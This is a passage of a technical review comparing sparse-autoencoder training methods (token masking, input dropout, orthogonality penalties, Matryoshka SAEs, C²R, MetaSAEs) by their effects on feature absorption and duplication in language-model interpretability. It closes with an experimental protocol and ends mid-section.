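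| Gemma 2 2B | 40 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 59.0 → 59.4 | 73.3 → 77.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 64.5 → 64.8 | 74.7 → 74.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 160 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 69.9 → 71.1 | 75.7 → 75.4 |

If the absorption score is 100 minus the percentage of cases with absorption, masking at an L0 of 20 cut absorption from 13.9% to 11.5% on Pythia and from 9.2% to 5.4% on Gemma. Masking reduced absorption at every L0 on Pythia, but on Gemma it increased absorption at L0s of 80 (from 1.0% to 2.7%) and 160.

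Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that masking helps less at a high L0 because an SAE with more active latents already learns more varied features. That could explain why a gain disappears, but not why absorption gets worse. They don't report repeated runs, so the worse result on Gemma and some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

The best evidence that masking itself reduces absorption comes from varying the masking rate on Pythia at an L0 of 20:

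| Masking rate | Absorption score | Explained variance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| 0.2 | 87.4 | 71.9 |
| 0.3 | 88.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 69.5 |

The absorption score rises with each increase in the masking rate. If masking had no effect, four runs would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. The gains in absorption score become smaller relative to the loss in explained variance. Going from no masking to a rate of 0.3 gains about 2.6 points of absorption score for each point of explained variance lost, but going from 0.3 to 0.5 gains only 0.65. The default of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable compromise for this SAE, though another width or model might need a different rate.

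### Why masking might reduce absorption

Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that masking breaks up features that usually occur together, which removes the incentive to merge them. This makes sense for features that depend on context, such as a word that usually follows another. It fits the spelling example less well, because the token "short" starts with S in any context. Replacing "short" with "..." removes both the "short" feature and the "starts with S" feature, and leaving it unmasked keeps both. Masking therefore never separates them, and the L1 saving that Chanin and colleagues calculated for absorption remains.

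Alternatively, masking may act a little like shrinking the dictionary. With nearly a third of positions holding "...", some latents probably specialize in the altered text, which leaves fewer for individual words such as "short". Absorption is lower in narrower SAEs, at least in the Gemma 2 SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied. A practitioner could check by counting latents that fire on masked text but almost never on ordinary text, and so would waste width in normal use.

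Masking could also give ordinary tokens more active latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, so if the "..." positions use few latents, the other 70% of positions can use more than the nominal 20, up to 20/0.7 ≈ 29. Absorption falls as the number of active latents per token (L0) rises, so this could explain why masking reduces it. Interpolating between the unmasked Pythia SAEs suggests that an L0 of about 27 would give the same absorption score as masking did. On Gemma, it would take an L0 of about 30, slightly above the maximum of 29, so extra latents can't be the whole explanation there.

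The reconstruction results give mixed support to the idea that these SAEs use more latents on clean text. More active latents should improve reconstruction, but at an L0 of 20, explained variance fell slightly on both models. At an L0 of 160, it rose by about a point on both, which is odd for SAEs trained only on altered text unless they do use more latents on clean text. Measuring L0 on clean text would show how large any increase is.

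The smaller changes in explained variance on Gemma, at L0 values of 20, 40 and 80, are weak evidence of a real effect because they could come from rounding. All eight Gemma values are multiples of 1/256, the spacing between neighbouring numbers in this range in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Each of the three changes is a single step of that size.

### Probing and unfamiliar data

Sparse probing trains a simple classifier for a concept, such as a profession or a language, on a small number of latents. High accuracy means a few latents carry most of the information about the concept. On Pythia, masking improved accuracy by about 2 points at L0 values of 20 and 40, but lowered it by 1 point at 80. On Gemma, it improved accuracy by 4 points at an L0 of 40 and lowered it slightly at the other L0 values. The gains were therefore not consistent, although Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe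 them that way.

Noise could also account for several of these gains. In Chanin's audit, a difference between two single scores was reliable only if it reached 3.5 points when the classifier used one latent, or 1.2 points when it used five. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't specify how many latents they used. Their accuracies of 73–80% are closer to the audit's average for one latent (72%) than for five (85%). If they used one, only the 4-point gain on Gemma would be large enough to be reliable. These thresholds come from rescoring a single SAE, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

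On eight datasets that differ from the classifiers' training data, masking improved the average AUC by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma at an L0 of 20. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. Classifiers that used the raw activations still did better than those that used SAE latents, with or without masking.

On Gemma, ordinary probing accuracy at the same L0 was slightly lower with masking, so masking may help mainly when the data changes. That would be useful for using a latent as a monitor, because a monitor has to work on text unlike its training data. But there is no test on changed data at a higher L0, where masking reduced absorption less.

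The two remaining benchmarks deserve little weight. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most closely tied to one class and checks whether this harms that class's classifier more than the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well switching off latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as a link between gender and profession. Masking changed TPP by at most 2.3 points in either direction. It raised SCR on Pythia from 8.4 to 20.2 at an L0 of 160, the largest change in the study.

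Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP as a benchmark. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the usual setting did not correlate with how well SAEs recovered the true directions. A 12-point gain in SCR may therefore not mean the dictionary is better.

Across five measures and four L0 values, masking raised 14 of 20 scores on Pythia and 10 of 20 on Gemma. This suggests that masking mainly helps with absorption at a low L0, and perhaps with unfamiliar data, rather than improving scores in general.

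None of these results measures duplication. Narayanaswamy and colleagues write that their latents are "less redundant", but they describe absorption as a sign of redundancy and never compare the latents' directions or explanations. Reducing absorption makes a general latent fire where it should, which can happen without changing the number of copies. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also leave autointerpretability to future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether masking makes latents easier to explain.

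The dictionaries were also narrow, with about five latents per dimension on Pythia and fewer than two on Gemma. Absorption grows with width, so masking would have more of it to fix in a wide SAE, and the results could be quite different.

### Replications and other uses of noise

Neither study appears to have a published replication as of December 2026. Both used the same layer of Pythia-160m, though Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the version trained on deduplicated text. A single follow-up study could train some SAEs with dropout and others with token masking on this model, then count duplicates and measure absorption in both sets.

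Other researchers corrupt SAE training data for different reasons. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. The training activations covered a wide range of masking levels, and the resulting latents' activations varied by less than 15% across levels. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on a mix of clean and corrupted images so that the dictionary would cover both. Like token masking, both are forms of augmentation. The 15% figure doesn't show whether the dictionary contains duplicates, because two copies of a feature could respond equally steadily to corruption.

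Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an idea much closer to the case for dropout. They added random noise to the latents' scores before the TopK step, expecting it to blur the distinctions between nearly identical latents and leave more general latents. This didn't work: in SAEs with 2,048 latents and k = 256, trained on a one-layer language model, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. The result was almost the same across thirteen random seeds.

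The noise mostly randomized which latents were active. In an SAE trained with less noise, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 active latents, compared with 32 expected by chance. Scores near the cutoff are very close together. In an SAE trained without noise, the 256th and 257th highest scores differed by a median of 0.0001, while the smallest noise that Baker and Li could add had a standard deviation of 0.05.

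Input dropout would disturb this choice too. If an activation has length 1 and its energy is spread evenly over 512 coordinates, a dropout rate of 0.2 adds noise with a standard deviation of √(0.25/512) = 0.022 to the score of a latent whose encoder row has length 1, about 220 times the median gap at the cutoff. Swapping two latents there does little harm by itself because both have low activations, so a typical activation is a more useful comparison. If k perpendicular latents share the energy equally, a typical activation is about 1/√k. The noise is about a third of this at k = 256, where a typical activation is 0.06, and an eighth at k = 32, where it is 0.18.

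Dropout is therefore riskier at a high k, but it should still do much less damage than the noise in Baker and Li's SAEs, for two reasons. Pan and colleagues' loss includes the ordinary term for clean inputs. Noise on the input also moves the scores of similar latents together, whereas independent noise on each latent gives even exact copies different scores.

In SAEs with learned thresholds, noise can also move L0 away from its target. When Baker and Li added noise to JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256, the actual L0 was 122 at the highest noise level and 331 at a moderate one. Comparisons between a JumpReLU SAE with dropout and a baseline should therefore start by measuring L0 on clean inputs.

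Without the noise, their design is a TopK SAE with a squared penalty on the scores. In the ordinary TopK SAE, 75% of latents fired at less than a tenth of the average rate. With the penalty, almost none did, but explained variance fell from 0.900 to 0.846. Baker and Li point out that a squared penalty is lower when a feature is split between copies. A dictionary whose latents all fire regularly may therefore contain more duplicates than one with many rare latents.

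Penalizing the weights is more similar to input dropout, which on average acts as a penalty on the product of encoder and decoder weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added a small squared penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m. With the penalty, more latents recurred across three random seeds, and steering the model with a latent succeeded about twice as often. The average autointerpretability score barely changed, similar to the poster's result for dropout. The recurring latents could still include duplicates, but the result suggests that penalizing weights can make a dictionary more reproducible without making it harder to explain.

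*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applied dropout inside the model being studied, rather than to an SAE's inputs. The models were small networks trained on several parity tasks (deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones). Dropout reduced the measured number of effective features by up to 50%, with the largest reductions in the narrowest networks. The paper suggests that each feature spreads over several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. An SAE trained on such a network would therefore have fewer features to find.

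Dropout on the SAE's own latents can encourage copies, depending on which latents it removes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) used nested dropout, which picks a random position in the dictionary and switches off every latent after it. Whenever the earlier of two copies is off, the later one is off too, so it can't serve as a backup. If each copy supplies half of a feature and the cutoff falls between them, the reconstruction gets only half. Training can lower the loss by giving the whole feature to the earlier copy. Nested dropout therefore discourages copies that fire together, which input dropout can't do.

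## Other training methods that reduce duplication

Input dropout corrupts the SAE's training data, whereas other methods penalize similar latents directly or change how the dictionary works. OrtSAE and C²R target near-copies most directly, while Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption the most.

### Orthogonality penalties

An orthogonality penalty raises the loss when decoder directions are similar. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces the idea to a 2024 post by Demian Till, who argued that an SAE may miss the true features if its directions can overlap freely.

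Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalize each latent for its similarity to its nearest neighbour:

$$L_{orth} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\;j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

Korznikov and colleagues add this penalty to the usual loss with a weight of 0.25. The C's are chunks of the dictionary, and comparing latents only within a chunk reduces the computation. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has 2.1 billion pairs, but splitting it at random into eight chunks of 8,192 leaves about 270 million to compare. About one random split in eight puts a given pair in the same chunk. They also tried computing the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, and it worked about as well. The penalty then compares each pair about once every 40 steps, or roughly 6,000 times in a run of 500 million tokens.

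On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE cut absorption by 65% compared with BatchTopK. It also cut composition, the merging of independent features into latents like "blue square", by 15%, as measured by how well a second SAE can rebuild the decoder directions. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour fell by a factor of 2.7. Explained variance fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.6% at layer 20 and from 76.9% to 76.2% on Llama 3 8B. Training took 4–11% longer, depending on the number of chunks.

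The abstract's claim of "9% more distinct features" refers to the 9% of OrtSAE latents that have no BatchTopK latent with a similarity of 0.2 or more. By the same test, 1.5% of BatchTopK latents have no OrtSAE match. A random direction would also count as distinct, since its nearest neighbour among 65,536 latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.10. The 9% may therefore include latents that represent nothing.

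The bigger risk is that OrtSAE's penalty pushes apart features that are related. The penalty uses the squared cosine, which changes fastest when two directions are 45 degrees apart and not at all when they are identical. It therefore pushes a pair with a similarity of 0.5 about three times as hard as a pair at 0.99, and exact copies get no push until something else separates them slightly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that a general feature and its special cases should be perpendicular, but that features at the same level, such as two breeds of dog, may overlap. OrtSAE penalizes both kinds of overlap. Overlap can also be harmless, because latents with similar directions can still fire correctly if the encoder compensates. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) describes how it can do this through its offsets, its scale or weights that differ from the decoder's.

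It is less clear why the penalty reduces absorption so much. Absorption turns the specific latent toward the general one, which the penalty discourages, but Suvorikova and colleagues show that the size of the turn depends on the two features' relative strengths. For the real "short" latent, the similarity was only 0.12, barely above chance. The penalty has little effect on such a pair, so OrtSAE may reduce absorption partly in some other way.

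Other versions of the penalty apply to different pairs of latents. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, sample 1,024 latents at each step and sum the squared dot products of all their pairs. Squaring removes the sign, so this version also pushes apart opposite latents, which often represent the two ends of one quantity. OrtSAE uses the highest signed similarity and leaves opposite pairs alone. Miller and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with the penalized SAE in place, and the model's accuracy on school maths problems didn't change significantly. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer. But the language model had adapted to the SAE, so these results provide little evidence about whether the original model's features are nearly orthogonal.

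*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes overlap between one latent's encoder row and another's decoder direction, to discourage an SAE from learning several latents for the same concept, such as "dog". The penalty applies only to the top level of a two-level dictionary. The paper reports that the penalty also greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

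### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each input several times, using only the first part of its dictionary each time except the last. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use the loss

$$L = \sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\cdot\text{auxiliary}$$

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In their main experiment, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

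This protects general latents because the early reconstructions can't use the specific ones. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later, and both features have a strength of 1. If the S latent fires on "short", the first reconstruction misses only the "short" feature, and its squared error is 1. If the later latent has absorbed the S direction, the S latent doesn't fire, so the first reconstruction misses both features and its error is 2. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the penalty by only about 0.06. In a BatchTopK SAE, absorption lets one more latent fire, but that latent would have to reduce the error by more than 1 to offset the increase.

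The Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05 at an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK split the information across three latents. Its nearest-neighbour latents were also less similar to each other, which fits the low redundancy that Zhang and Wang measured for this design.

The nested loss acts on only some duplicates. If one copy lies inside a prefix and the other outside it, the reconstruction from that prefix lacks whatever the later copy supplies, so training favours giving the whole feature to the earlier copy. But two copies in the same group are always available to the same reconstructions, so no term of the loss separates them. The last group contains 34,816 latents, or 53% of the dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that redundancy can also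 remain within a prefix. Its remedy retrains the SAE repeatedly and carries over the encoder rows of the most influential latents, which left a core of 197 after seven cycles. This helps researchers reuse the same latents across SAEs, but the selection doesn't compare latents with each other, so two copies could both end up in the core.

Drawing the prefix lengths at random moves the boundaries. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports experiments on a small model trained on children's stories, uses ten prefixes per batch and reorders the latents so that the most active come first. With this method, a general latent for female words kept firing on names such as "Lily", even though those names had their own latents. A boundary still rarely falls between two adjacent latents, so absorption between them remains possible. Bussmann and colleagues found that random prefixes did about as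 well as fixed ones, or slightly worse.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately than BatchTopK SAEs, explaining 70% of the variance at an L0 of 40, compared with 72%. In the children's-story model, they often performed like an ordinary SAE 0.4 times their size. Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because absorption is an efficient way to reconstruct with few active latents. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller prefixes less weight, the language model's loss returned to the BatchTopK level, but absorption got worse.

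Estimates of the extra training time range from 15% (Korznikov and colleagues) to about 50% (Bussmann and colleagues). Korznikov and colleagues also warn of "hedging", in which the narrow early part of the dictionary merges correlated features because it has too few latents to separate them.

### C²R

Cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, penalizes similar latents according to how they fire across a whole batch:

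$$L_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2+\|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\right)$$

Here n is the number of latents, j(i) is the nearest neighbour of latent i, ρᵢ is their cosine similarity (set to zero if negative), and Zᵢ lists the activations of latent i on every input in the batch.

C²R penalises two copies of a latent more than a single latent that does the same job, while L1 and TopK treat the two cases alike. Suppose a feature occurs at strength 1 on 100 inputs in a batch. If two copies each fire on 50 of them, each copy's activations across the batch have an L2 norm of √50 ≈ 7.1, for a total of 14.1. If one latent handles all 100 inputs, the total is 10. The L1 penalty is 100 in both cases, and both use one active latent per input, so the ordinary loss is the same.

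C²R's penalty on activation lengths doesn't favour merging copies that always fire together in fixed proportions. If one copy fires at 0.7 and the other at 0.3 on all 100 inputs, their activation vectors have lengths 7 and 3, which add up to 10, the same as for a single latent firing at 1. The abstract describes the method as penalizing "co-activation", but each length depends on only one latent's activations. TopK already discourages copies that fire together, so the two constraints complement each other. Like OrtSAE, C²R also pushes similar directions apart, and it pushes harder on latents that fire often and strongly.

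The mathematical argument that C²R reduces absorption holds only under a condition that was met by 88.1% of the absorption pairs Jin and colleagues checked. At the median of their measurements, the sum of lengths is lowest when the specific latent absorbs about 10% of the general feature, so even in theory a little absorption remains.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five runs, and the dead-latent rates come from a separate measurement. The output score is the share of the language model's original output distribution that the reconstruction recovers.

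| Method | Output score | Mean similarity to nearest neighbour | Absorption | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.90% |

Matryoshka had clearly lower absorption than C²R in this test, although Jin and colleagues write that C²R's was the best. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, but C²R had lower absorption in every other setting the team tried, including two larger models, so it is probably somewhat better. 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, a drawback that its own paper doesn't report, and these could account for some of the latents counted as distinct.

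We can't tell from the mean similarity how many duplicates each method removed. BatchTopK's mean of 0.333 could arise because 29% of latents have a neighbour with similarity 0.9 and the rest are at chance level, or because nearly every latent has a moderately similar neighbour. With OrtSAE or C²R, the mean is about what random directions would give, so very few latents can be near-copies.

Choosing which pairs to penalize is essential. Jin and colleagues warn that shrinking the lengths of unselected pairs would merge independent features, and they tested two less selective versions:

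| Version | Output score | Mean similarity to nearest neighbour | Absorption | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no penalty | 0.960 | 0.332 | 0.199 | 0.921 |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.924 |
| C²R on all pairs, not just nearest neighbours | 0.944 | 0.566 | 0.026 | 0.949 |
| C²R without the similarity weight | 0.844 | 0.433 | 0.052 | 0.987 |

Both versions made the latents more alike than training without a penalty did, and both damaged the language model's output. But they also had the lowest absorption and the highest autointerpretability scores, so anyone choosing by those two measures alone would have picked the worst dictionaries.

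Although C²R is selective, it can still penalize distinct features. For Zhang and Wang's two pronoun latents, the weight ρ² is 0.58, so C²R penalizes them more than half as strongly as it would exact copies with the same activations. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for distinct features with moderately similar directions. They chose a penalty weight of 5, the strongest that didn't hurt reconstruction. At 10, the output score fell to 0.952. C²R uses the same chunks and five-step schedule as OrtSAE and takes slightly longer to train.

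### MetaSAEs

Nearest-neighbour penalties can miss a latent that combines several others, because it may be only moderately similar to each of them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, targets these composite latents by training a small second SAE, called a meta SAE, on the main SAE's decoder directions. The penalty on latent i is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where d̂ᵢ is the meta SAE's reconstruction of its direction. With a direction of length 1 and σ² = 1, the penalty is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0.37 if the meta SAE returns nothing. Training alternates between ten steps on the main SAE, with the meta SAE frozen, and five steps on the meta SAE. The meta SAE had only 1,800 latents for 20,480 directions, so it had to learn directions that many latents share. It would probably notice a large cluster of near-copies but could miss an isolated pair.

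On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. A version of the autointerpretability score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A milder setting reduced the correlation by 3.5% and raised the error by only 1.8%. The results changed in the same direction on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, but those SAEs had not finished training.

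Tripling the penalty's weight from its best setting raised the error by 13–20% and made the features' firing more correlated than with no penalty. Levinson attributes this to an overly strong penalty forcing directions apart even when what they share is real.

None of this measures duplicates. Copies that fire on different inputs have almost no positive correlation, so reducing the average correlation may not remove them. On Gemma, the ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies", covering both the food and the web browser sense. The MetaSAE had one latent for food and two for the web sense, which may be duplicates of each other. Levinson describes those two as covering that sense "from slightly different angles".

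### Mutual feature regularization

Mutual feature regularization trains several SAEs at once and rewards them for learning similar latents. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* that a direction found by several SAEs is more likely to be a real feature. In synthetic data, a latent's similarity to its match in another SAE correlated at 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* offers related support, since SAEs trained on two embedding models recovered a growing set of stable features as the SAEs got larger.

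For N SAEs, the penalty is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\left(1-\mathrm{MMCS}(W_a,W_b)\right)$$

where MMCS finds each latent's most similar latent in the other SAE and averages those similarities. The method also restarts an SAE from new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

On GPT-2 small, the method lowered reconstruction error by 17.5% relative to the baseline at k = 6 (from 0.00160 to 0.00132), but raised it by 8.6% at k = 30 (from 0.00105 to 0.00114). The paper reports the improvement as 21% because it divides by the new error instead of the old one. These SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens, and inserting their reconstructions raised the language model's loss from 3.1 to between 9.4 and 10.1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would work on properly trained SAEs.

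The penalty may even increase duplication. Several latents in one SAE can match the same latent in another, so the penalty falls if a latent without a good match becomes a copy of a neighbour that has one. The penalty can also remove real features, because it discourages latents unique to one run, even interpretable ones. Training five SAEs also takes about five times as much computation as training one.

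### Where input dropout fits

Unlike OrtSAE and C²R, input dropout doesn't penalize similar latents directly. Its extra pass also adds much more compute to training than OrtSAE's penalty does.

No published study appears to have compared input dropout with any of these methods. C²R and OrtSAE are therefore better first choices for anyone who needs fewer near-copies now, because their papers give numbers for both the benefits and the drawbacks. A researcher could also combine dropout with either method, since each adds a separate term to the loss.

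| Fault | Methods that address it directly | Input dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that fire together | TopK, by limiting active latents; OrtSAE and C²R, once the directions differ slightly | No penalty if the copies are exact |
| Copies that fire on different inputs | C²R, by favouring a single latent; OrtSAE, once the directions differ slightly | Makes near-copies less useful; no penalty if exact |
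| Copies in separate experts | Scale SAE, if the experts are active together | Not tested |
| Splitting that loses the general latent | Matryoshka | Not tested |
| Absorption | Matryoshka; C²R | Not tested |
| Composite latents | MetaSAE | Not tested |
| Many latents sharing one massive direction | Subtracting the first principal component | Could make it worse, since large coordinates get the most noise |
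| Dead latents | Centring the activations; the auxiliary loss | No published count |
| Different latents in each run | Mutual feature regularization | Not tested |

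## How to test whether a remedy works

A small team could test whether input dropout helps, because SAEs on a model as small as Pythia-70m take little compute to train. Measuring the effect is harder, because the usual benchmarks are too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs, and SAEs with random parts score surprisingly well on them. This test therefore counts distinct latents directly and compares dropout with controls that each rule out one alternative explanation.

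### What the standard benchmarks can detect

In May 2026 Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. The audit scored 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench's artificial data and checked whether those with higher scores also had a higher MCC, which measures how well an SAE recovers the planted features. It also trained four Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many prefix lengths each training step used. A test of dropout would be similar, since an SAE trained with dropout is also a small variation on an ordinary one.

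| Score | Rank correlation with MCC | Variance due to design | Variance due to training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents alive | Not reported | 78% | 0% |
| Reconstruction error | Not reported | 39% | 0% |
| sae-probes, one latent | Not reported | 27% | 8% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Not testable | 25% | 26% |
| Autointerpretability | Not testable | 16% | 11% |
| TPP, ten latents | −0.03 | 10% | 13% |
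| SCR, ten latents | 0.65 | 9% | 45% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.70 | 5% | 71% |

The remaining variance comes from changes between checkpoints of the same run. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. The sae-probes benchmark is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well when SAEs differ a lot, but among similar SAEs, differences in its one-latent score come mostly from the seed. The sae-probes version is much steadier. TPP is close to useless at its usual setting because, by Chanin's formula, two single scores have to differ by 0.039 before the difference is reliable, and the average score is only 0.025. SCR's correlation with MCC depends on how many latents it switches off, falling from 0.65 with ten latents to −0.64 with 500, where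 better SAEs tend to score worse.

Only seven of the 34 scores in the audit clearly separated the four designs. The share of live latents was the steadiest, so a few runs should show whether dropout kills latents. None of the 34 scores counts duplicates, so a team has to measure the noise in its own duplicate counts.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a working SAE, so that each latent added some other latent's direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerpretability scores stayed within noise because they depend only on the encoder, but RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Shuffling leaves the set of decoder directions unchanged, so it can't affect a duplicate count or coverage. It wouldn't change any of the measures plotted on Pan and colleagues' poster. A test of dropout therefore needs at least one measure that uses the encoder and decoder together, and reconstruction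 error on clean inputs is the simplest.

### How well random dictionaries score

Good reconstruction isn't enough to show that a remedy works, because an SAE can explain much of the variance without recovering the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) planted 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and trained SAEs with the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among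 the most common.

This setting is very crowded, with the number of active features equal to 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 4% in SynthSAEBench. The failure rates and TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong dictionary.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some weights fixed at random values. These are the BatchTopK results on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160, with standard deviations over three seeds:

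| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Random decoder, never trained | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Decoder kept within 0.8 similarity of its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Random encoder, never trained | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

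The abstract's claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is a bit strong. It relies on choosing the best baseline separately for each score, and full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Still, the gaps are small given how little the baseline dictionaries learned.

An SAE with a random decoder is especially useful for testing a remedy for duplicates, because it has no duplicates and would get a perfect score for unique latents. If dropout moves a dictionary's diversity toward that of the random decoder, and its explained variance falls toward the random decoder's too, the extra diversity is probably noise.

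### The protocol

1. **Choose the main outcome.** Count distinct live latents at a fixed dictionary width, and decide how large a gain would justify the cost.
2. **Match the runs.** Use the same width, L0, text and batch order in every arm. Give the arms the same set of starting seeds, so that each dropout run has a partner with the same initial weights.
3. **Match the compute.** Give the baseline a second pass like dropout's, but with a dropout rate of zero. Also train an ordinary SAE for twice as many steps, to check whether the compute would be better spent that way.
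4. **Sweep the dropout rate.** Try 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on two seeds, choose a rate, and test it on five new seeds.
5. **Fix the measurements in advance.** Write down the similarity thresholds (such as 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97), the order in which deduplication removes latents, and the reference bank.
6. **Evaluate every SAE on clean, held-out activations.** Report L0 and reconstruction error outside the first principal component.
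7. **Report dead latents beside duplicates**, with the number of tokens used to count them.

The zero-rate baseline in step 3 also gives the auxiliary loss the same relative weight in both arms, so the arms differ only in the noise.

L0 needs checking even if the SAEs being compared were trained with the same k. After training, BatchTopK SAEs use a fixed threshold estimated from training activations. If that estimate includes activations corrupted by dropout, L0 on clean inputs may differ from k.

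The recipe in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* needs little enough compute for the sweep. It trains on 5 million tokens for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, so it uses each activation about 16 times. The final comparison should use much more text, since Ghosh and colleagues found that latents were still changing long after reconstruction had levelled off. At two bytes per number, 500 million Pythia-70m activations take up about half a terabyte. Running the language model once and feeding each batch to all the SAEs is easier than storing the activations, and guarantees that the SAEs see the same data. A team testing dropout should also follow Ghosh and colleagues in dropping beginning-of-text tokens and any activation more than ten times the reference length.

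#### How many seeds

If the outcome has a standard deviation s between training runs, a difference between two averages of S runs each is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

To be significant, the difference between the two arms' means must exceed 2.3s with three seeds per arm or 1.5s with five, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. Chanin gives the formula for these thresholds but prints about 1.6s and 1.0s, which would lead readers to accept too many differences as real. Even with five seeds per arm, a true difference has to be about 2s to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. s must be measured across separate training runs, because scoring one SAE repeatedly measures only the noise in the benchmark.

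The test should compare averages across seeds rather than best runs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found in a ten-seed check that the seed can substantially change how well an SAE learns the planted concepts. Its main synthetic results report the best seed, which suits its aim of showing that good solutions exist. The test should also be two-sided. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that dropout inside small networks reduced their number of effective features, so dropout on an SAE's inputs could also do harm.

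#### The reference bank

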